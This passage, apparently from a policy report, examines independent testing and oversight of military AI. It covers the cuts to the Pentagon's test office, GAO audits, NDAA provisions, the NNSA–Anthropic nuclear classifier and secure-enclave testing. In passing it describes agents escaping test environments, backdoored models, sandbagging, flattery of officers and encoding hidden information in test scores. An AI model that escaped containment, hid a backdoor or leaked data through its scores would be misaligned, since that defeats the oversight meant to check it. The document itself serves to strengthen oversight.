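Independence depends partly on who appoints the body's head and controls its budget, because testers who could lose their jobs for failing a system will tend to pass it. It also depends on access to raw data. A body that reads only the supplier's summary of a drone model's tests cannot tell whether the supplier left out images of snow.

A third consideration is whether the body can stop a system from entering service. If it cannot, a programme manager can ignore its findings and field the system anyway. The last consideration is who receives the findings. An official who wants the system can suppress an unfavourable report, but a legislature that receives it can ask questions or withhold money.

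Few bodies have independence, testing staff, full access to test records, and the power to publish findings and stop a system. A supplier's own red team may see every test log but has no right to publish them. A defence minister can stop any system but has no testing staff. British responsible-AI officers work for the organisations whose projects they oversee.

### How often to inspect

No body can check everything, so it has to make cheating unprofitable by inspecting a sample. Suppose a supplier could save S by cheating on a deliverable. The body inspects a share q of deliverables, an inspection detects cheating with probability d, and a supplier that is caught pays a penalty F. On average, honesty is then cheaper when

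q × d × F > S

Suppliers have a financial reason not to fabricate test results if the expected penalty exceeds what they would save. If a supplier could save $2 million by fabricating part of the drone model's test log, the penalty is $20 million and inspectors detect half of the fabrications in the deliverables they check, the body has to inspect more than 20 per cent of deliverables (q × 0.5 × 20 > 2, where q is the share inspected). The required share rises sharply if inspectors are worse at detecting fabrications.

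| Chance that an inspection detects cheating | Share of deliverables to inspect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

If inspectors detect less than a tenth of the cheating, no amount of inspection will deter it. Inspection also fails if the penalty is too small. If the buyer can withhold only $3 million, a supplier that cheats loses an average of $1.5 million even when the assurance body inspects every deliverable, which is less than the supplier gains by cheating. If officials waive the penalty half the time, the body has to inspect 40 per cent of deliverables instead of 20.

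The inspectors must choose their sample at random, because a supplier that can predict the sample will cheat on the rest. The model also assumes a supplier that knows the odds and cares only about money. Most importantly, it covers only deliberate cheating. A supplier that is unaware of a backdoor in its model cannot be deterred. Finding honest mistakes costs much more than deterring dishonest suppliers, since a body that inspects 20 per cent of deliverables and detects half the faults in them will find only one such mistake in ten.

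### The Pentagon's operational test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is probably the best-documented independent assurance body in any defence ministry. Congress created it in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. The reasons included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In 1986 Congress also put the office in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers attack a system with real munitions to see what it survives. It did so after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

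The President appoints the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. For major weapon programmes, the director approves the plan for operational tests, and the Pentagon may not decide on full production until Congress has the director's report on the results. The office can delay a weapon but cannot veto it, because the Secretary can still go ahead after a bad report.

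The office's main sanction is therefore publicity. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office is "the hammer" that makes the armed services test thoroughly, because the press and Congress read its annual report (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025). The office has always had weaker control over its resources, because the Secretary whose weapons it judges proposes its budget and can cut its staff.

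### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and promised to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its statutory role and place more trust in the armed services.

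The case for a smaller office has some support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He called the office burdensome as well as valuable. Greg Zacharias, once its chief scientist, conceded that it did many things the law did not require, such as finding new test methods. But he said the services lacked the staff to take over those tasks, and predicted that the reduced office would fail at its mission.

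An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites press reports with another explanation, that the cuts were retaliation for adding Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, to the list of programmes the office oversees. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention Golden Dome. Whatever the motive, he was able to remove most of the office's staff without changing the law that makes it independent.

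### What GAO found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026. The figures below come from GAO and from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's research budget.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
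| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Budget | $336.1 million (fiscal 2026) | $112.4 million (requested for fiscal 2027) |

The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost four. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. In the inspection model, more work per officer lowers the share of deliverables checked, and less expertise lowers the chance that a check finds a problem.

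The cuts also disrupted the office's access to raw test data for about two months, because they ended contractor support and a nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the data. Some officers lost secure workspace for classified programmes. One question GAO put to Congress was whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for test data.

Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office closed two directorates, including one that handled emerging technologies. Losing that directorate is bad for the testing of military AI, although the office rebuilt its cyber team faster than most others. According to GAO, the cyber team had ten posts before the cut, five just after it and nine by January 2026. The land-warfare team went from 19 posts to four and then to five.

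The shorter oversight list is harder to interpret. GAO found that some programmes had left it because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office had decided they no longer needed oversight. But the list had contained between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the previous four years, so ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a drop of 92 in one year.

Many AI programmes may never reach the list. Action officers worried that the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes, and GAO asked whether it should.

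The evidence shows a loss of oversight but does not yet show any harm from it. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Such a case would be hard to find after only a year, especially if nobody tested for the fault.

### The budget and the public reports

Congress did not accept Hegseth's savings for 2026. It gave the office $336.1 million, slightly less than the $348.7 million the Pentagon had spent on it in 2025. It also passed section 904 of that year's defence act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

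Four months later, the Pentagon requested two-thirds less money for the test office. Funding for live-fire testing would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million, and a $76.5 million line for test activities and analysis would disappear. Over the same year, the Pentagon's total request for research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. The test office's share of that total would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents per $1,000. Section 904 does not seem to have protected the office, presumably because the Secretary decides what counts as enough.

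On 30 July 2026 the office removed the public links to 25 years of annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO, 2026). By late August, readers needed a Pentagon identity card to use the collection. Defense News repeats an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

This concern is reasonable, because AI makes it much easier to combine facts scattered across thousands of pages. But foreign intelligence services have had years to copy the old reports. POGO found that anyone with the files' addresses could still reach them on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, and it has since republished them. Federal law also requires an unclassified version of each annual report with no restrictions on distribution. The office could put sensitive details in a classified annex and keep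 publishing its verdicts.

The Center for Public Integrity reports that the office's annual reports also disappeared from the web after the attacks of September 2001. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, later favoured restoring them. In Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022), a critic accused the office of caving to pressure when it left performance data on more than 20 programmes out of its public report for 2021. The omission came years before the staff cuts, so formal independence had not fully protected the office then either.

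Congress can still read the reports, but voters and journalists can no longer easily see what Congress knows. Because the office relies on embarrassment, suppliers and programme managers have less to fear from a bad report that few people will read, which reduces the penalty in the inspection model.

### The responsible-AI staff

DOT&E evaluates weapons of every kind. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, oversees "responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews that work.

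The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month, or 126 per filled post. The office told GAO it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of GAO's findings, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

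The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. Air Force officials, for example, had struggled to learn from other organisations while setting up their own oversight. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter setting how often it must meet, and GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage.

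GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents in four cases said no requirements for the system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and respondents in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. Ten cases are too few to represent the whole department, but it is worrying that several organisations could not describe basic safeguards for the system they were asked about.

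More staff would not make the CDAO independent. Its responsible-AI division's job is to speed up AI adoption by building trust in the technology, so the same people promote it and check it. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved the CDAO down a level. Its head used to report to the deputy secretary and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing new technology.

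### Section 1533

Congress has given the same office a larger role. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), created a team to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The level of assessment should match the risk of the use. The Secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

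The deadlines are generous:

- 1 June 2026 for setting up the team
- 1 January 2027 for choosing organisations to lead on each kind of AI application
- 1 June 2027 for the framework
- 1 January 2028 for the assessments

The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of each step, and the team closes at the end of 2030. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that developers release new frontier models many times a year. A planning model that enters service today could be several generations out of date before anyone has to assess it.

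They also criticise the definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. The most powerful models may have few users. A planning model for 60 officers at a headquarters could influence an entire campaign and still fall outside the rule. As with certification tiers, a threshold based on potential harm would be better.

The team is weak as an assurance body. The head of the CDAO leads it, and its members include the officials who buy equipment for each service. The act gives it no power to keep a model out of service and sets no pass mark, although Congress had some reason to avoid writing into law numbers that would soon be obsolete. The framework could still be valuable because it would give independent testers a common standard to apply.

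### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Some officials can stop a system. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for research and engineering must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The deputy secretary can waive this process for an urgent military need.

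The reviewers are senior enough to refuse a programme manager, but they belong to the department that wants the weapon and run no tests themselves, so their review can be no better than the evidence they receive. DOT&E has professional testers and reports directly to Congress, but it has no veto. The two would work better together if the reviewers could not approve a weapon without DOT&E's written verdict.

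The review also has a narrow scope. It would cover the drone model if the drone chose and attacked targets by itself, but generally not if an operator selected every target. The planning model is not a weapon, so the review would not cover it even if officers followed most of its advice.

### The defence bill for 2027

A bill in Congress would turn the review into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill's requirements for covered systems include a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The bill also sets testing criteria, under which DOT&E would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Performance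 against such adversaries is the hidden property that an ordinary demonstration is least likely to reveal.

The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help with the honest mistakes that sampling tends to miss, since every other unit with the same model could learn from one unit's near miss. The repository would work only if units reported their own mistakes. Operators who expect punishment will keep quiet, so the people who run the repository should not also decide on careers or contracts.

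The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, and recommended a new command to handle training, doctrine and operations for them. Its plan for faster deployment with stronger tests is coherent, but it depends on a test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. Unless Congress also provides the money, the office will have fewer people to carry out its new duties.

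The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, so these provisions were not yet in force and could still change.

### Civilian institutes and company auditors

A ministry could also rely on people outside the armed forces. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, has expertise that military testers often lack, as its work on jailbreaks and sandbagging shows, and it has no weapon programme to protect. But it depends on developers for access to their models, and it cannot keep a model off a military network. Its staff also know more about language models than about how a headquarters plans an attack.

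Section 1533 could make such work useful to the Pentagon, because the framework must include procedures for using assessments by other federal agencies. A civilian institute could test a language model once for general weaknesses, and military testers could then focus on the planning model's particular job, if both tested the same version.

Private auditors could also provide assurance. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, leading AI companies promised to hire outside auditors. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do so by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

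| Body | Who appoints and pays | Access to raw data | Power to stop fielding | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | President and Senate; Pentagon budget | Yes, though a contractor manages it | Can delay full production | Secretary and Congress |
| Section 1533 team | Secretary of Defense | Unspecified | None of its own | Secretary, who briefs Congress |
| Senior review | President; Pentagon budget | What the programme provides | Yes | Secretary |
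| UK AI Security Institute | British government | What developers share | None | Ministers and, in part, the public |
| Accord auditors | The company | What the company shares | None | The company first |

An auditor hired by a company can see more than most outsiders, but the company can replace an auditor who causes trouble. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and it still missed the aircraft's main dangers. The Accord's auditors would be more credible if the government assigned them to companies and paid them from a fund that all the companies paid into. They will also examine companies, whereas a ministry needs a judgement on one version of a model in one military role.

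### Expertise, delay and capture

The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the firms that build them, so a strictly independent body may have less expert inspectors. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a fully independent team detects 20 per cent of cheating and so must inspect half of all deliverables. A team of experts with industry ties detects 80 per cent but reports only half of what it finds, so its effective rate is 40 per cent and it needs to inspect only a quarter. With these invented numbers, the less independent team deters cheating better. In practice, however, the faults it did not report would probably include the most serious ones.

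DOT&E used to handle this problem by hiring experts from nonprofit research centres that do not sell weapons. LaPlante called them people "you can't just grab off the street", and Kendall wished he had been able to use them when he ran Pentagon acquisition. Ending their contracts arguably did more harm than cutting many of the civilian posts. A ministry that wants to test AI should restore this kind of arrangement before trying to recruit hundreds of its own specialists.

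The strongest argument against independent review is that it causes delay. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, a somewhat unreliable weapon today may save more lives than a reliable one in five years. That can be true, particularly for a cheap drone that replaces something worse. But the trade makes sense only if commanders know how unreliable the weapon is, which requires someone to measure it.

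Cutting testers is also a poor way to save time. The law still requires the director's report before full production of a major weapon, so a smaller office must either take longer or look less closely. Involving testers early would help more, because they could collect evidence during development instead of waiting until the supplier has finished. A December 2025 GAO report, cited in the letter from Warren's office, found that the Pentagon's policies for its main acquisition routes largely omitted this practice. According to the letter, the department had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

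Capture occurs when a body comes to serve those it is supposed to check. Friendly relations, the hope of a job with a supplier, or fear of budget cuts can cause it. A fixed term would give the director some protection, and a right to publish unclassified verdicts would make silence easier to notice. Congress could also tie the test office's budget to the spending it oversees. A budget of 0.1 per cent of the research and development funding that the Pentagon requested for 2027 would be about $344 million, close to what the office received in each of the previous two years.

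## Which requirements can work in classified acquisition

An independent test office cannot judge a system that its staff are not allowed to see. Much military AI runs on classified networks, handles classified data or belongs to a programme whose existence is secret. American agencies classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, and people need a security clearance at that level to read it. Agencies also put the most sensitive programmes in compartments, which people with a top-secret clearance can see into only if an official decides that they need to know what is inside.

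### What secrecy changes

The first effect is a shortage of testers. Few people are good at attacking language models, few of those hold clearances, and a new clearance can take many months. Suppose that one skilled tester in 50 would think of the attack that makes the planning model name an informant. A cleared team of six would have an 11 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.98⁶), and the ministry would need 114 cleared testers for a 90 per cent chance. A public contest with 464 entrants, like the one Gray Swan ran in 2026, would almost certainly include one.

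Compartments then limit what those testers can see and share. The red team may have to work with invented intelligence reports because it has no access to the real ones, and the auditors of the model's internals may never see the red team's findings. If three secret drone programmes use the same open vision model and one finds a backdoor, the other two may never hear about it. An AI bill of materials would help only if somebody had permission to search all three programmes' lists.

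A classified network also cuts the model off from its supplier. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for jailbreaks and strengthen its safeguards when a new one appears. On an isolated network, the company cannot see attacks or the model's mistakes. The model there stays vulnerable to a new jailbreak until somebody carries an update across and testers check it. The ministry has to do the monitoring itself, with staff cleared to read the logs.

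Suppliers often refuse to hand over weights because they fear theft. But a model can run on an isolated network only if its weights are on a machine there, so the government or its cloud provider already physically has them. The ministry may still lack permission to examine them. The obstacle to an interpretability audit could therefore be a clause in the licence, which the ministry can negotiate before it buys the model.

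The testers usually can't publish their results. A supplier whose model passes a secret test gains no reputation with other customers, and those customers get no warning if it fails. Legislators with the right access can still read the findings, but journalists and most outside experts can't.

### Where secrecy helps

Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to train their models on the test questions. Any buyer can ask for confidentiality, but classification adds isolated machines, guarded rooms and criminal penalties for leaks. Testers can therefore reuse a classified set of questions for longer than a public one. They can also use realistic material, such as genuine sensor data on enemy vehicles.

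The protection is incomplete because a supplier's own cleared engineers often install and maintain the model, so the testers have to keep the questions from them as well. Bad questions may also stay in use longer, because few people could notice broken tasks like those OpenAI found in a public programming benchmark. Before a ministry rejects a model for failing the questions, it should have a second cleared team try a sample of them.

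### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented attempt at AI testing that involves secret information concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the US nuclear stockpile within the Department of Energy, worked with Anthropic to detect people seeking help with such weapons. NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude models. *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, reports that the red-teaming took place in a top-secret cloud run by Amazon Web Services.

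NNSA then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as worrying or harmless.

Neither side could share its best data for testing the classifier, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated similar ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

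In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of 80. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is a genuine attempt at misuse, that classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every genuine attempt it caught.

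The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. It flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic built both the classifier and the test from material that NNSA was willing to share, so the 94.8 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier handles questions that touch on what NNSA held back. NNSA could measure this by running the classifier on classified prompts in its own cloud and telling Anthropic only the score.

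A ministry could use the same method for the planning model. Its intelligence staff would write a shareable list of signs that someone is trying to identify informants, the supplier would build a filter, and cleared testers would try it on real files. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and the supplier needs little access to secrets. It suits dangers experts can describe in advance, which rules out most backdoors and unintended objectives.

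### Agreements to test frontier models

Other government testing covers more developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow evaluation before and after a model's release, including in classified environments. Specialists from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Before signing, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

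Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing that version shows what the model could do for an attacker who had defeated the safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A ministry that wants to know whether insiders can misuse its planning model has to test it with the safeguards on.

In June the President added a second arrangement through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted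 partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the resulting framework, citing people briefed on it. The government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes the results more useful to later buyers.

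The framework excludes open models, however. NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products, so a supplier could build a military system on a model that never went through this review. The scheme's coverage in practice is also unclear. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

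The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, but it would replace some of the scrutiny that a benchmark gets when it is public.

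Some of this secrecy is unnecessary, because a government can protect its test questions and still publish who runs the tests, how long the testers have and what happens after a failure. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework. The White House was still withholding the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

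These arrangements mostly examine how a model could be misused. A military buyer also has to know how the model behaves with authorized users, for example whether it flatters senior officers. The eight companies that agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks could all pass a test of cyber abilities without showing how their models treat those users.

### Section 6603

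Congress has come closer to addressing the buyer's problem in section 6603 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies, "to the greatest extent possible", to publicly available models on classified systems. An agency therefore can't skip those policies just because a model is publicly available.

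The section also requires test standards proportionate to risk, including benchmarks and methods for judging performance, safety, lawfulness and other qualities in common uses such as translation and object recognition. It separately requires standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they acquire it, while they still have bargaining power. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track similar qualities in the AI it already has, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

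Section 6603 sets no deadline for the standards, no pass mark and no penalty. It also applies only to the intelligence community, so if an intelligence agency and an army headquarters license the same planning model, the section protects only the agency.

### Test methods and a test range under NSPM-11

The White House's NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, applies to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It contains three relevant orders with deadlines.

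| Order | Due | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 | Instructions on sensitive national security issues |
| Computing roadmap | 3 September 2026 | A plan for secure computing, which should include an AI test range |
| Standard test methods | 3 October 2026 | Methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, at suitable classification levels |

No public announcement appears to confirm that officials met any of these deadlines. That is weak evidence of delay, since the annex is secret and the test methods may be too. The memorandum requires officials to submit the methods to two presidential advisers for review, but to publish them only "where appropriate".

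A shared set of methods would be particularly useful in compartmented programmes, because reviewers who can't see each other's data could at least know that "80 per cent recall in snow" means the same thing in each programme. The methods must also cover how to verify that a high-security system meets its requirements and how to sustain it afterwards, which should include retesting. Another order, also due by 3 October, calls for shared exchanges of AI data and models that staff can reach from several separate networks. If the exchanges also carried fault reports, one drone programme could warn the others about a backdoor.

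The test range is further away, because the roadmap is only a plan and the range depends on Congress providing money. It could let testers run agents against realistic classified files without connecting the agents to real operations. This separation matters because agents can break out of tests. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their users' intent, especially during testing. Their examples include agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems. On a classified network, a test in which an agent did any of these things could leak classified information.

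### Test tools for three levels of secrecy

The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have also asked industry for tools to evaluate AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes the two parts of their project, Mystic Depot. The first is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any supplier's model, runs tests on it and writes a report. It should handle agents, adversarial tests and tests with people involved. The second is a method for writing benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Suppliers had until 24 March 2026 to respond.

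The benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models as a baseline. They must also measure whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which is arguably the most important result for a planning model.

The ministry could make good use of its scarce testers by testing at three levels. Hundreds of uncleared people could attack the planning model in an invented crisis on an ordinary network. Automated tests with the same structure could then run on secret data, and a few cleared experts would examine only the cases where the results differed.

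The ministry can't simply add up test results from different classification levels. Suppose the planning model makes no serious error in 299 unclassified scenarios and 59 classified ones. At 95 per cent confidence, these results support a claim that the serious error rate is below 1 in 100 on unclassified scenarios, but only below 1 in 20 on classified ones. Combining them assumes that real intelligence reports are no harder for the model than invented ones, which is doubtful because real reports contain abbreviations, gaps and deliberate deceptions.

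### Tests without full disclosure

Sometimes the ministry will not show the supplier its test questions and the supplier will not show the ministry its model's weights. One technical answer is to run the test in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

1. Both sides inspect and approve a small test program.
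2. The enclave's hardware issues a signed statement that it is running exactly that program.
3. The supplier sends in its encrypted weights, and the ministry sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

Even the score can leak information, because a dishonest supplier could train its model to fail chosen questions and encode the information in the total. With 1,000 questions, a score can carry about ten bits per run, or roughly two letters of text, while a pass-or-fail result carries one bit.

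Chipmakers already sell processors with secure enclaves, including some for AI. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, often after tampering with hardware in their possession. This record will not reassure a supplier that fears a government's own laboratories could do the same. Enclaves also suit automated tests better than red-teaming, because red-teamers need to read the model's answers to improve their attacks. A sealed program could compare the drone model's labels with the correct answers, but it would struggle to judge whether a battle plan was sound.

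A signed test record solves a smaller problem and is easier to adopt. Before the test, the parties compute a hash of the model's files and another of the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The testers then sign a record containing both hashes, the date and the result. An inspector can later confirm that a fielded drone carries the tested model without seeing the questions or understanding the weights.

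Digital signatures are a mature technology that software companies routinely use to protect updates. A signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the recorded test was any good. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, but for large models, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

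A ministry could require signed records now. Civilian use of enclaves suggests that they are ready for trials on small models. The generated prompts in the nuclear project are less elegant than signed records or enclaves, but they have published results.

### Which requirements are feasible

The table compares what each requirement needs in a classified programme. Its last column shows which judgements rest on documented practice and which are inference.

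| Requirement | Access | Cleared staff and time | Disclosure | Feasibility | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Working model on a secure network | Small expert team for weeks | Faults to the supplier, without secret details | Good | Evidence from NNSA and CAISI |
| Changed-condition tests | Working model and classified test data | Many people to write tests, few to run them | Limits to every user | Good for drones, moderate for planning | Mostly inference; the tools are at the request stage |
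| Interpretability audits | Weights, and permission to examine them | Very few specialists, for hours to weeks | Weights to the auditors | Moderate for drones, poor for planning | Inference |
| Assurance cases | Records from every compartment | One or two fully cleared reviewers for months | All known doubts to the approving official | Moderate | Inference |
| Contract evidence | Supplier's logs and training records | Few, mostly before the award | Supplier's trade secrets to the buyer | Good | Inference from ordinary contracts |
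| Independent review | Raw results from many programmes | Permanent staff and secure rooms | Verdicts to cleared legislators | Moderate | Evidence of obstacles from GAO |

Contract evidence should come first because secrecy affects it least. A supplier creates most of its training records and test logs before the model reaches a classified network, so uncleared staff can often check them unless the supplier trained the model on classified data. If the contract also permits examination of the weights, the ministry can decide later whether an audit is worthwhile.

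Red-teaming is possible, since NNSA did it in a top-secret cloud, but it is doubtful whether a cleared team can be large and varied enough. A ministry could hold a public competition to attack the unclassified version of a model, then ask cleared testers to adapt the successful attacks to the secret version.

Changed-condition tests benefit most from secret data, but their results have to reach people with low clearances. A ministry will want to hide from its enemies that a drone model fails in snow, but the test is pointless if the soldiers who launch the drone don't know this either. One solution is to give units a simple rule, such as "do not use in snow", at a low classification level and keep the scores and reasons at a higher one.

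Interpretability audits are the hardest to staff, because researchers who understand a model's internals seldom hold top-secret clearances. They may not need clearances for the drone model, since they can search an unclassified version for backdoors before the ministry retrains it on secret images. Cleared staff would then have to repeat the search on the final version, which is realistic with an automated scanner. An audit of the planning model, however, still needs expert judgement.

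Compartments interfere most with the assurance case, which has to combine evidence that secrecy keeps separate. If each reviewer sees only one part, all of them may rely on the same attentive officer as a safeguard without noticing that the others do too. At least one reviewer therefore needs access to everything. Others can read a version that states each claim and the strength of its evidence but omits the secret details.

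The evidence of trouble is clearest for independent review. The Pentagon's test office now has far fewer staff, and GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes in some form, and whether the office needs more secure workspace. An inspector without a secure room can't read the test data. A lack of secure workspace would be among the cheapest of these problems to fix.

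## Which requirements last under wartime pressure

A ministry that pays for secure rooms and cleared testers in peacetime may still drop the tests once fighting starts. Five factors largely decide whether a requirement survives: whether it is imposed by law or only by policy, how many days it adds, whether it runs automatically, who can waive it, and whether the people it delays can see how they benefit.

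### A commander's calculation

Suppose a new version of the drone model would save two soldiers' lives a day compared with the version in service. A ten-day test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people. On average, waiting costs 20 lives and saves five, so a humane commander would skip the test. If the same test takes half a day, waiting costs one life and saves five. In general, a test is worth its delay when

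p × H > c × d

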